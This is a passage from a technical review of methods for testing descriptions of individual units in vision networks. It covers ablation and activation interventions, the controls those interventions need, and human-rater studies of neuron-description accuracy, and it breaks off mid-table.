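Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, for their effect on its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when he set the 12 neurons to their average values, or to their values from other questions about capitals, almost nothing changed. Their activations barely varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing had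 therefore removed a nearly constant signal, and he found no evidence that the neurons carried information about any particular question.

Mean ablation, which sets z to the unit's average activation, preserves a constant signal of this kind, but the unit may never take that value. If a unit's activation is 10 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.1, so mean ablation adds a faint trace of the concept to nearly every image. Such traces may explain why, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), setting channels to their means damaged convolutional networks for small photographs more than setting them to zero did.

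Resampled ablation takes z from another image, so the unit always has a value it can produce. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this approach on a vision encoder, replacing the activations at the positions of dots in one image with activations from a different image. The new value may still be inconsistent with the rest of the layer, which represents the original image. The result also depends on which other image is used. If both photographs show snow, swapping a snow unit's activation changes little, even if the network relies on that unit.

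Forced activation sets z to a high value. It tests whether the unit can produce an effect, whereas ablation tests whether the network depends on the unit. If the value is far outside the unit's normal range, the output may break down, and the researcher could mistake the damage for the unit's function. A value that the unit sometimes reaches on its own is safer.

All these interventions act on a trained network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that the network was trained with the unit present, so removing it afterwards doesn't show whether the network needed to develop such a unit.

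### Removing units from a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) combined Network Dissection's labels with ablation. They labelled the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. They then set channels to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still distinguish one kind of place from all the others. Guessing would give 50 per cent on this test.

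For "ski resort", the four channels that did the most damage when removed one at a time had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the results of removing whole groups of channels.

| Channels removed | Ski resort against other places | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

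Four of the 512 channels thus accounted for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing on ski resorts. The pattern was similar for other places. Removing the 20 most important channels for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average. The researchers ranked the channels on training images and measured the accuracy loss on separate photographs, so selection alone does not explain the large drops.

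The right-hand column shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a described unit does. Ski resorts are one of 365 classes, so misclassifying every ski resort image would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so removing the 20 channels also damaged some other classes.

This experiment is stronger evidence that the channels matter than that their labels are correct. Bau and colleagues chose the channels by their effects, then looked at the labels and judged them relevant to ski resorts. But many outdoor concepts would seem relevant. In a stricter test, people who see only the labels would predict which classes will lose accuracy before the channels are removed. This would also reveal any snow channels whose removal doesn't affect how well the model recognizes ski resorts.

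### Selective units and average damage

Morcos and colleagues had earlier asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 8 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. The researchers set each unit to zero in turn and recorded the change in the network's average error on test images.

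A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage from removing it. In a simple network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels also did no more damage than removing others.

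This doesn't show that units with clear descriptions are unimportant. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes and say that they did not measure it for features. An accurate snow detector would respond to ski resorts, glaciers and snowfields, so its class selectivity would be low. In the scene classifier, the channels that best matched a concept were those important to many classes. Averaging the error over all images is also a problem on ImageNet, where a unit that matters for a single class affects one image in a thousand. Averaging explains less of the result on the ten-class datasets.

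Later studies disagreed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) recounts that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units in 2018, but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively. Also in 2018, Ukita found that removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. Some researchers have since turned from ablation to penalising or rewarding selectivity while a network learns. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concludes from such work that selectivity matters mainly early in training.

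### Erasing trees and adding doors

Interventions are easier to interpret in an image generator because their effects are visible in the picture. Bau and colleagues also studied a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into a realistic image. A unit in a GAN becomes active before the picture exists, so describing it as "tree" means that trees tend to appear in the picture where it is active.

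The researchers used a segmentation program to find the trees in pictures of churches generated by a GAN. They ranked the 512 units of one layer by how closely their activation matched the trees, then set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. Buildings stayed intact, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

They also picked the 20 units that best matched doors and forced them on at chosen positions. They set each unit to the 99th percentile of its activations, which keeps it within its natural range. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, and their size and style suited the scene. The same activations almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree.

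These experiments test descriptions better than the one on ski resorts, because the researchers selected units by their match to a concept and then checked whether that concept appeared or disappeared. But they intervened on 20 units at once, so the result validates the group, not each label. Nearly half of the tree area remained, which implies that other units help generate trees. In another GAN, which generates kitchens, a unit that matched windows was inactive in many pictures with large windows.

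The failed doors show that a unit's effect can depend on the rest of the picture. *GAN Dissection* (2018) reports a similar result for a GAN that draws conference rooms. Removing 20 units for tables or chairs made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated it. The researchers suggest that chairs are hard to remove because a conference room is defined by having them. Both results come from GANs, which are older than the diffusion models now in common use, so they may not carry over to those models.

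### Deleting neurons that respond to text

MILAN's developers directly tested whether its descriptions are useful for choosing where to intervene by using them to repair a classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with 1,000 pictures per class, and wrote the correct class name in the top left corner of half of these training pictures. In the test pictures, the name was random and usually wrong. The classifier had learned to rely partly on the text, so its accuracy was 58.8 per cent on these pictures, compared with 69.9 per cent without misleading text.

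MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 units examined contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers ranked these units by how much accuracy on ordinary validation pictures fell when each was removed alone, then deleted them cumulatively, starting with the least important. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points. When the researchers ranked and deleted units in the same way without regard to their descriptions, the gain was less than 1 point. The descriptions therefore added information that the ranking alone did not provide.

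The figure of 4.9 points is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting units. When they chose the stopping point from ordinary validation pictures, they deleted eight units and gained 3.1 points, about 28 per cent of the loss caused by the text. The sorting may also have kept some of the most harmful units in the network, because half of the validation pictures carry a correct label and a unit that recognises labels well would look important.

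A second experiment in the same study grouped all the neurons of an ImageNet classifier by the form of their descriptions. Deleting neurons whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions reduced accuracy faster than deleting neurons in random order. Deleting those whose descriptions contained very dissimilar words reduced accuracy less than random deletion did.

Differences between layers could produce much of this pattern. Neurons described with adjectives were most common in early layers, and neurons whose descriptions contained dissimilar words were most common in late ones. Morcos and colleagues found that ablation did more damage in early layers in all three of their networks. Ablating random neurons from the same layers would show whether the descriptions mattered beyond the neurons' position, but the random orderings in this experiment did not control for layer.

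### When ablation changes nothing

Suppose a classifier outputs "ski resort" when its total evidence for snow exceeds 4, and that evidence comes from two units that each contribute 5 whenever there is snow. Removing one unit still leaves a total of 5, so the output changes only if both are removed. A researcher who tested the units separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Real networks often have duplicate units. In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, several channels matched the same concept, such as "airplane" or "head". Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, argue that redundancy is the main obstacle to studying CLIP's neurons by ablation, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others compensate when a researcher removes one. Later layers may also change their output to compensate for a missing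 signal, which researchers call self-repair.

Their solution is to follow a neuron's contribution along one route. A neuron in CLIP's image transformer can influence the output in three ways:

- Its direct effect goes straight to the output, without passing through any later layer. In CLIP this is nearly constant across images.
- Its second-order effect passes through the later attention heads, which move information between image patches, and from there straight to the output.
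- Its indirect effect is the total change in the output when a researcher replaces the neuron's activation, including whatever later layers do in response.

Gandelsman and colleagues calculated the second-order effect by multiplying the neuron's activation on each patch by each later head's attention to that patch, applying the head's fixed weights, and adding up the results. They compared indirect and second-order effects on ImageNet photographs by replacing each with its average for all neurons in layer 9 of the transformer. Accuracy was 52.3 per cent when they replaced the indirect effects and 29.6 per cent when they replaced the second-order effects. They attribute the smaller loss of accuracy from replacing the indirect effects to self-repair.

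The lower figure measures what the neurons contribute along the chosen route, before the rest of the network responds. It doesn't predict the result of switching the neurons off, which the indirect effect measures. Both figures are for a whole layer, so they show compensation by later layers more clearly than redundancy between individual neurons.

Each of CLIP's neurons also had a significant second-order effect on less than 2 per cent of images, and the researchers could replace the effect on most other images with its average without losing much accuracy. If ablation changed the answer on half of the images where a neuron matters, overall accuracy would change by at most 1 percentage point. Testing a snow unit on random photographs could therefore produce a null result simply because few of them contain snow.

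If switching off a unit has no measured effect, a researcher can repeat the test using only images that activate the unit. The researcher can also measure the score for the relevant class as well as the final answer, because a confident network may give the same answer even when that score drops. A further test is to switch off all units with similar descriptions together. If this has an effect but switching off each unit separately does not, the units are probably redundant.

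Even then, the group may contain more units than necessary. Yavuz copied activations into 12 neurons at a time to make three language models answer with an intermediate step instead of the final answer. For example, when asked for the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country, a model should answer "France" instead of "Paris". This reversed the model's preference between the two answers in 28 cases. In 17 of them, he found two non-overlapping subsets of neurons that were each enough to reverse it.

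### Controls for an intervention

Removing any large group of units may damage a network, so researchers compare the effect of removing their chosen units with that of removing random ones. *GAN Dissection*, for example, identified 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws in generated pictures. Removing them improved a standard image-quality score from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17.

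However, random units are often too easy a comparison, because many are already inactive on the test images and setting them to zero changes nothing. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) gives figures that show how much this matters. It introduces HONES, a method for finding neurons that are important for particular tasks in vision-language models. The neurons are in the language-processing part of the model and have no descriptions, so the study tests only their importance. The tasks were answering questions about an image, reading text in it, writing a caption and choosing the caption that fits.

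For each task, the researchers masked 1 per cent of the neurons and measured the relative loss in performance. The table gives the average over the four tasks.

| How they chose the neurons | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Highest average activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| At random | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Choosing the most active neurons, regardless of what they contribute, caused about half as much damage as HONES. A researcher who compared HONES only with random neurons would therefore overestimate how much the method had found.

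A better control for a described unit is another unit from the same layer that is about as active on the test images and, ideally, has connections of similar strength to the next layer. Repeating the test with many such units would show how often an effect of the observed size arises by chance. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) intervenes on features and uses a random control with the same image, number of features and amount of noise.

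Matching units for activity doesn't show that an effect is specific to the described concept. To show that, the researcher also needs to test units with other descriptions and measure outputs that should not change. Removing snow units should lower the "ski resort" score more than the "bedroom" score, and removing bed units should do the reverse. If both groups lower both scores equally, the units affect the scores, but their descriptions don't explain how.

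Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison across four tasks by masking neurons that HONES had selected for only one task and measuring performance on all four. The table shows the percentage drop in performance for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with negative numbers for improvements.

| Neurons selected for | Questions | Reading | Captions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
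| Reading only | −0.5 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Captions only | 0.5 | −2.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Retrieval only | 0.3 | −2.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Masking each group of neurons did the most damage to that group's own task. Masking random neurons changed the scores by up to 1.1 per cent, so the smallest differences may be noise. A similar table with descriptions as rows and image classes as columns would be a good test of output-based claims about vision units. MILAN's text experiment has only one row of such a table, because it compared text units with units in general and not with a group that had some other description.

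### Large effects and wrong words

A large and specific ablation effect doesn't confirm the wording of a unit's description, because ablation tests the unit without using the description. Removing a unit that responds to large white areas will lower the score for "ski resort", just as removing one that responds to snow would. To tell the two apart, researchers also have to vary the images. On photographs of white-tiled bathrooms, removing a white-area detector should change the scores for indoor classes, while removing a snow detector should have no effect.

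The text experiment is similarly ambiguous. The class names in the training pictures always appeared in the top left corner, so some of the deleted units may have responded to any high-contrast marks there. Deleting them would have improved accuracy whether or not "words and letters" was the right description. Moving the names to another corner, or replacing them with meaningless marks, would show which features of the writing the units respond to.

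## What human raters find when they check descriptions

Checking whether "snow" describes a unit requires knowing which images contain snow. Tests with generated pictures rely on an image generator for this, and the correlation scores for LINE's labels relied on SigLIP's ratings. Both kinds of model make mistakes. People are the obvious alternative because they will read the descriptions, but they also make mistakes, and paying them to look at thousands of images is expensive. Until recently, researchers mostly asked people about only the few images that activate a unit most.

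### Rating and describing top images

Studies usually ask workers on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate how well a description matches a unit's top activations. As the pets example showed, this measures a form of recall and cannot detect when a description is too broad.

MILAN's descriptions can also be compared with human ones, because three workers wrote their own descriptions of each unit in its training data from the unit's 15 top images. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports training MILAN without the annotations for one network, then measuring how closely MILAN's descriptions of that network's units matched the human ones. The measure, BERTScore, compares two texts using a language model's embeddings of their words, so "puppy" can partly match "dog".

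| Network left out of training | Network Dissection | MILAN's captioner alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, places | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, places | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The captioner alone lacks the step that penalises phrases likely to suit any unit, so the last two columns show what that step adds.

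MILAN's lead over Network Dissection is harder to interpret. MILAN was trained on thousands of other annotations by the same pool of workers, so it had learned their phrasing as well as what they noticed, whereas Network Dissection returns only a label. A third method, Compositional Explanations, writes logical formulas such as "cat OR dog" and scored only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers attribute this partly to its smaller vocabulary, but the unnatural form of its answers probably lowered its score too.

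The MILAN paper presents the comparison as a sanity check on the models inside MILAN, not as direct evidence that MILAN is a reliable tool. The comparison also shows how well the training carries over to unfamiliar networks. MILAN scored between 0.28 and 0.52 when it was trained on 90 per cent of a network's units and tested on the rest. It scored 0.34 when trained on convolutional networks and tested on a vision transformer, and 0.27 when trained on image generators and tested on classifiers.

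If three annotators independently write similar descriptions, the images have something in common that is easy to see and name. This agreement is useful because nobody can test a description that each reader understands differently. But all three annotators saw the same 15 images, so their agreement is not three independent observations of the unit. The annotators who saw images for the probable blue detector agreed with CLIP-Dissect on "underwater", and they were probably all wrong. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because the images may have nothing in common or two things in common, or the annotators may have been in a hurry.

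### Predicting activations without a description

When a description predicts a unit's activations badly, the unit itself may be hard for people to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied this separately, without using descriptions. As Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, people looked at the images that activate a unit most and least, then predicted whether another image would activate it strongly.

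A person can do well at this task by spotting a pattern that has no name, such as the spoke-like arrangement shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. The task therefore measures how intelligible the unit is, and no describer can affect the score. *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* takes its title from its main conclusion.

Results from this task could help explain why a description is bad. If people can predict a unit's activations from example images but not from its description, the description has left out something they can see. If they also fail with the examples, rewording the description is less likely to help. But the examples come from the two extremes of the unit's range, so success with them does not prove that people understand its weaker activations.

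### Estimating correlation from 180 images

People can test a description over a unit's whole activation range by labeling the entire probe set. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) made this affordable in *Beyond Top Activations*, the published version of the 2025 preprint. They used the correlation score, which had the best record in NeuronEval, with human labels for the concept vector.

A worker sees a description and 15 images and selects the images that contain the concept, without being asked about the unit itself. Each set of 15 costs 6 cents, or 0.4 cents per image. Having three workers check each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would therefore cost $600 per description, and a study of a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

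Labelling a random sample would be cheaper but would usually miss a rare concept. If 50 of the 50,000 photographs contain the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84 per cent chance of including none of them, in which case no correlation can be calculated.

The researchers' solution, model-guided importance sampling, starts from the fact that correlation is an average. Write āᵢ for the activation on image i after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and c̄ᵢ for the concept value treated in the same way. Then

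correlation = (1/n) Σ āᵢ c̄ᵢ.

Some images contribute far more to this sum than others. When a concept occurs in one image in a thousand, c̄ᵢ is about 31.6 for images that contain it and −0.03 for the rest. If two images activate the unit equally strongly, the one with the concept contributes about a thousand times as much as the one without it. The estimate varies least when each image's chance of being drawn is proportional to the size of its contribution, |āᵢ c̄ᵢ|.

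The researchers can't calculate this in advance, because the concept values are what they are paying workers to find out. They use SigLIP's guesses instead:

1. Run SigLIP on every photograph to estimate whether it contains the concept.
2. Make 80 per cent of the draws in proportion to |āᵢ c̄ᵢ|, using SigLIP's estimate for c̄ᵢ, and the other 20 per cent completely at random.
3. Have workers label the photographs drawn.
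4. Weight each photograph by p/q, where p is its chance under random sampling and q its actual chance.

The last step corrects for the uneven sampling. A photograph that was 50 times as likely to be drawn as it would be at random counts one-fiftieth as much. The random draws keep photographs that SigLIP misjudges from being excluded altogether and cap any one photograph's weight at 5. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the method needs about one-thirteenth as many images for the same accuracy.

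How much it helps depends on how well SigLIP recognises the neuron's concept, which the table reports as AUC. The researchers gave each of 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons a concept from ImageNet's classes and broader categories, so that they could calculate the true correlation from existing labels. They then estimated that correlation from 180 images. The errors in the table are averages relative to the true correlation.

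| SigLIP's AUC | Neurons | Error, random sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

When SigLIP performs near chance, guided sampling does no harm, but it doesn't reduce the work for human raters either. Descriptions that models recognise poorly therefore still take a lot of work to check.

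### When mistakes outnumber the concept

Rater errors are especially damaging when a concept is rare. Suppose again that 50 of 50,000 images contain it, and that a worker gives the wrong answer for 13 per cent of images, the rate that Oikarinen and colleagues measured for the preprint. The worker marks about 44 of the 50 images, but also about 6,500 that don't contain the concept. A unit active on exactly the right 50 images would then have a correlation of only about 0.07 with these labels, instead of 1.

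The preprint's figure came from five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". For the published version, the researchers tested ten neurons, with nine workers labelling each of 600 images per neuron, and measured an error rate of about 23 per cent. At that rate, the perfect unit's correlation falls to 0.04. Some of the apparent errors may come from mistakes or ambiguities in ImageNet's labels. But workers earned 5 cents per set of 15 images and spent about one second on each image, so a high error rate is not surprising.

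A majority vote among three workers is not enough. If each worker is wrong 23 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 13 per cent of the time, which again produces more than 6,000 false positives.

Bayesian rating aggregation replaces the vote with a probability. Let β be the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has looked at it, η the error rate, and k the number of workers out of m who said yes. Bayes' rule then gives

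probability / (1 − probability) = [β / (1 − β)] × [(1 − η) / η]^(2k − m).

The researchers set β to 0.05 for every image. With three workers and an error rate of 0.23, the results are as follows.

| Workers who said yes | Majority vote | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.66 |

Two yes votes out of three are now only weak evidence that an image contains the concept, because most images lack it and two raters are more likely to be wrong than the image is to be one of the few that contain it. This version is called the uniform prior. A second version, the SigLIP prior, sets β to SigLIP's estimate for the image, so the result combines human and model judgements.

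Oikarinen and colleagues report that Bayesian aggregation needs about a third as many ratings per image, and that the two techniques together make an evaluation about 40 times cheaper. For 1,000 neuron-description pairs, that reduces the cost from about $90,000 to $2,160.

The formula assumes that workers err independently and at the same rate on every image. But an ambiguous description can mislead all three workers in the same way, and asking more people wouldn't correct that. The researchers tried a version in which the error rate varies from image to image, but it did slightly worse.

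They also measured agreement among raters with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the test with ten neurons, kappa was 0.395 for the workers and 0.774 for three of the researchers, so more careful raters do agree more. In the main study it was 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for a vision transformer. The test used ImageNet categories chosen to be fairly unambiguous, whereas the main study used whatever the describers produced, including "Undetermined Selectivity" from MAIA. The error rate in the main study may therefore be higher than 23 per cent.

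### Five describers, 200 neurons

The main study used 100 random neurons from the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 from the last layer of ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. Three workers labelled 180 images for each description. On the test neurons, this gave an average error of about 25 per cent with the uniform prior and 20 per cent with the SigLIP prior, which is accurate enough for averages over 100 neurons but not for judging a single description reliably.

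To save money, the researchers first scored eight describers automatically, with SigLIP in place of the workers. One of these, Linear Explanations, is a 2024 method by Oikarinen and Weng that describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Here it could use only one concept, like the others. It exists in two versions, which learn from ImageNet's class labels and from SigLIP's labels. *Beyond Top Activations* gives these automatic scores:

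| Describer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP labels | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Linear Explanations, class labels | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |

MILAN scored below Network Dissection on both networks, although its descriptions had been much closer to human wording in MILAN's own comparison. That comparison used different networks, and SigLIP may handle vague phrases poorly, but the reversal suggests that a description's similarity to human wording is a poor guide to how well it predicts activations. Both methods were at a disadvantage on the transformer because they are designed to use a map of activations across the image, and the researchers had only a single number per image.

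The results also depend on the choice of late layers in ImageNet classifiers. Broden has few of the animal species that neurons in these layers respond to, so Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on images of places.

Workers then judged descriptions from five of the methods. The table gives the average correlation under three ways of combining their ratings.

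| Describer | ResNet-50, majority vote | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, majority vote | ViT, uniform prior | ViT, SigLIP prior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP labels | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.149 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.157 | 0.115 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.117 | 0.100 |
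| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| MAIA | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.087 |

All of these scores are low. For a unit that is either on or off, and on for only a few images, correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall. A description of such a unit would score about 0.15, the average reported here, if only 15 per cent of the images that activated the unit contained the concept and only 15 per cent of the images containing the concept activated the unit. This comparison exaggerates how bad the descriptions are, because real activations vary continuously and the remaining rating errors probably lower the scores. Still, the best describer in the study usually left most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained.

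Some descriptions score poorly partly because the neurons themselves are hard to describe. The researchers saw no very high scores for ResNet-50, whose neurons are active on many images and often respond to unrelated things. One responds to both trains and invertebrates. A few transformer neurons were much easier to describe and had correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats.

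Linear Explanations came first in every column, but its lead varied in size. The researchers tested each comparison with a t-test, and the table gives the p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a lead at least that large if there were no real difference.

| Linear Explanations against | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, uniform prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
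| CLIP-Dissect | 0.060 | 0.002 | 0.430 | 0.004 |
| INVERT | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.004 | <0.001 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.020 | <0.001 | 0.043 | <0.001 |
| MAIA | 0.001 | <0.001 | 0.006 | <0.001 |

With the uniform prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant on either network. The other p-values are only a rough guide, because they don't quite match the published averages and standard errors. For INVERT on the transformer, those figures give a p-value of about 0.02 instead of the reported 0.004.

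Absolute scores also depend on how researchers run the study. In the preprint, Oikarinen and colleagues used two workers and 90 images per description. On ResNet-50 with the uniform prior, the five published scores are 22 to 36 per cent lower than the preprint's. The order of the methods hardly changed. Linear Explanations led both times. Describe-and-Dissect was ahead of CLIP-Dissect in the preprint, by 0.158 to 0.150, but that gap was smaller than the standard error of either score. Comparing scores within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies.

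### Why the language models did not win

MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect can write detailed sentences, which were sometimes the best descriptions. For example, MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" scored higher than the other methods' labels for one ResNet-50 neuron. On average, though, both methods scored below CLIP-Dissect, which only picks words from a list. They are also slower. Describing the whole ResNet-50 layer takes an estimated 5 minutes with CLIP-Dissect, 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect and 255 hours with MAIA.

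*Beyond Top Activations* gives two reasons. Methods based on language models focus on the images that activate a neuron most, which makes their descriptions too specific for its weaker activations. The quality of their descriptions also varies more from neuron to neuron. On the first attempt, MAIA produced no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the transformer neurons, so the researchers had to run it again. Linear Explanations is the only one of the five methods that fits its description to the full range of activations.

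The first reason is plausible but incomplete, because CLIP-Dissect came second even though it ignores everything below the top 100 images by default. Those 100 images do cover more of the range than the 15 or so that the other methods start from, and a single common word tends to be broader than a sentence. Testing the explanation properly would require giving the same language model images from the whole range and checking whether its descriptions improve.

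The raters may also have misjudged detailed descriptions more often, which would lower those descriptions' scores even when they were right. The raters were not experts, and the researchers acknowledge that such workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge. The instructions told workers to look up unfamiliar terms such as "ground beetle", but few people will do that for a task that takes 15 seconds. A long description also gives a hurried worker more to check.

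Neither method ran on its original language model. MAIA used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and Describe-and-Dissect used the small Llama 3.1 8B. The results therefore don't show how well the same designs would work with current models. The researchers think language-model describers might do better on sparse-autoencoder features, because these tend to respond to fewer things and so their top images represent them better.

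### SigLIP as describer and judge

Linear Explanations, the winning describer, chose its concepts using SigLIP's labels, and SigLIP also influenced the evaluation. If SigLIP mislabels rocky slopes as ibex, Linear Explanations may describe a rocky-slope neuron as "ibex", and a score based on SigLIP's outputs would count that description as correct.

The SigLIP prior is a bigger concern than the sampling because it directly affects the labels, while the weights correct for SigLIP's preferences in the sampling. If SigLIP assigns a probability of 0.001 that an image contains the concept, the combined probability is only 0.04 even when all three workers say that it does. If SigLIP assigns 0.9, the combined probability is still 0.73 when two of the three workers say that it doesn't.

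Replacing the uniform prior with the SigLIP prior raised every describer's score. Linear Explanations gained the most on both networks, rising from 0.102 to 0.245 on the transformer. This fits the suspicion that SigLIP favours it. But MAIA, which isn't built on SigLIP, also more than doubled its score on the transformer, so part of the increase probably comes from removing human errors.

The uniform prior and the majority vote are fairer ways to judge Linear Explanations because they combine the ratings without using SigLIP. Linear Explanations still comes first under both, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is small. The researchers got very similar results with SigLIP 2 as the prior, but SigLIP 2 is a newer model of the same family, so this doesn't settle whether the SigLIP prior was fair. They had also tried DINOv3, a less closely related model, on the ten test neurons. Using it as the prior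 in the main study would need no new ratings.

The human study included only the SigLIP version of Linear Explanations. The version that learns from class labels would also have been a useful comparison, since it had the second-highest average in the automatic scoring.

In one check, they picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest in meaning to each class name in a new dataset, then used AUC to measure how well that neuron detected the class. This check involved neither raters nor SigLIP's judgement of images.

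| New classes | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations is ahead again, though only by 0.001 on places. This lead makes it less likely that its success in the human study was due only to SigLIP. Descriptions score well on this check if they help find a good detector for a named class, so the check is less informative about neurons that respond to textures or to several things.

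### When a model can replace the raters

On the ten test neurons, where the researchers knew the true correlations, they compared human ratings with SigLIP alone. SigLIP's scores were about as accurate as 100 ratings combined with the SigLIP prior, or 800 ratings with the uniform prior. The best method therefore depends on how many ratings a researcher can afford for each description:

| Ratings per description | Cost | Most accurate method |
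|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | Under $0.40 | SigLIP alone |
| 100 to 1,000 | $0.40 to $4 | Ratings with the SigLIP prior |
| More than 1,000 | Over $4 | Ratings with the uniform prior |

The main study used 540 ratings per description, which is in the middle range. By this estimate, its results with the uniform prior are less accurate than SigLIP's automatic scores would have been. Results that depend less on SigLIP are noisier, and the study was too small to avoid this trade-off.

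*Beyond Top Activations* reports that the error of SigLIP alone is only about 15 per cent higher than that of the human study. It recommends SigLIP as a cheap alternative but still treats human evaluation as the gold standard. The automatic scores also ranked the five describers in nearly the same order as the human ratings did with the SigLIP prior, and in exactly the same order on the transformer. This agreement is partly circular because SigLIP contributed to both rankings. With the uniform prior, MAIA drops from third to last on the transformer.

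The thresholds in the table come from ImageNet categories, which SigLIP mostly recognises well. Using more images would not reduce its errors on an unfamiliar concept, because it would make the same kind of mistake on each one. Ordinary workers may be no better than SigLIP at judging whether an X-ray shows lung opacity. The researchers suggest that checking descriptions in a specialist field may require expert raters.

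## How much one description leaves out when a unit responds to several things

A low score from raters can mean that the describer chose the wrong words or that no single concept fits the unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 1.0 on 100 pictures of dogs, 0.6 on 300 pictures of wheels and 0 on the other 9,600 images in a probe set of 10,000. No picture shows both a dog and a wheel.

| Description | Top 100 images it fits | All 400 activating images it fits | Correlation |
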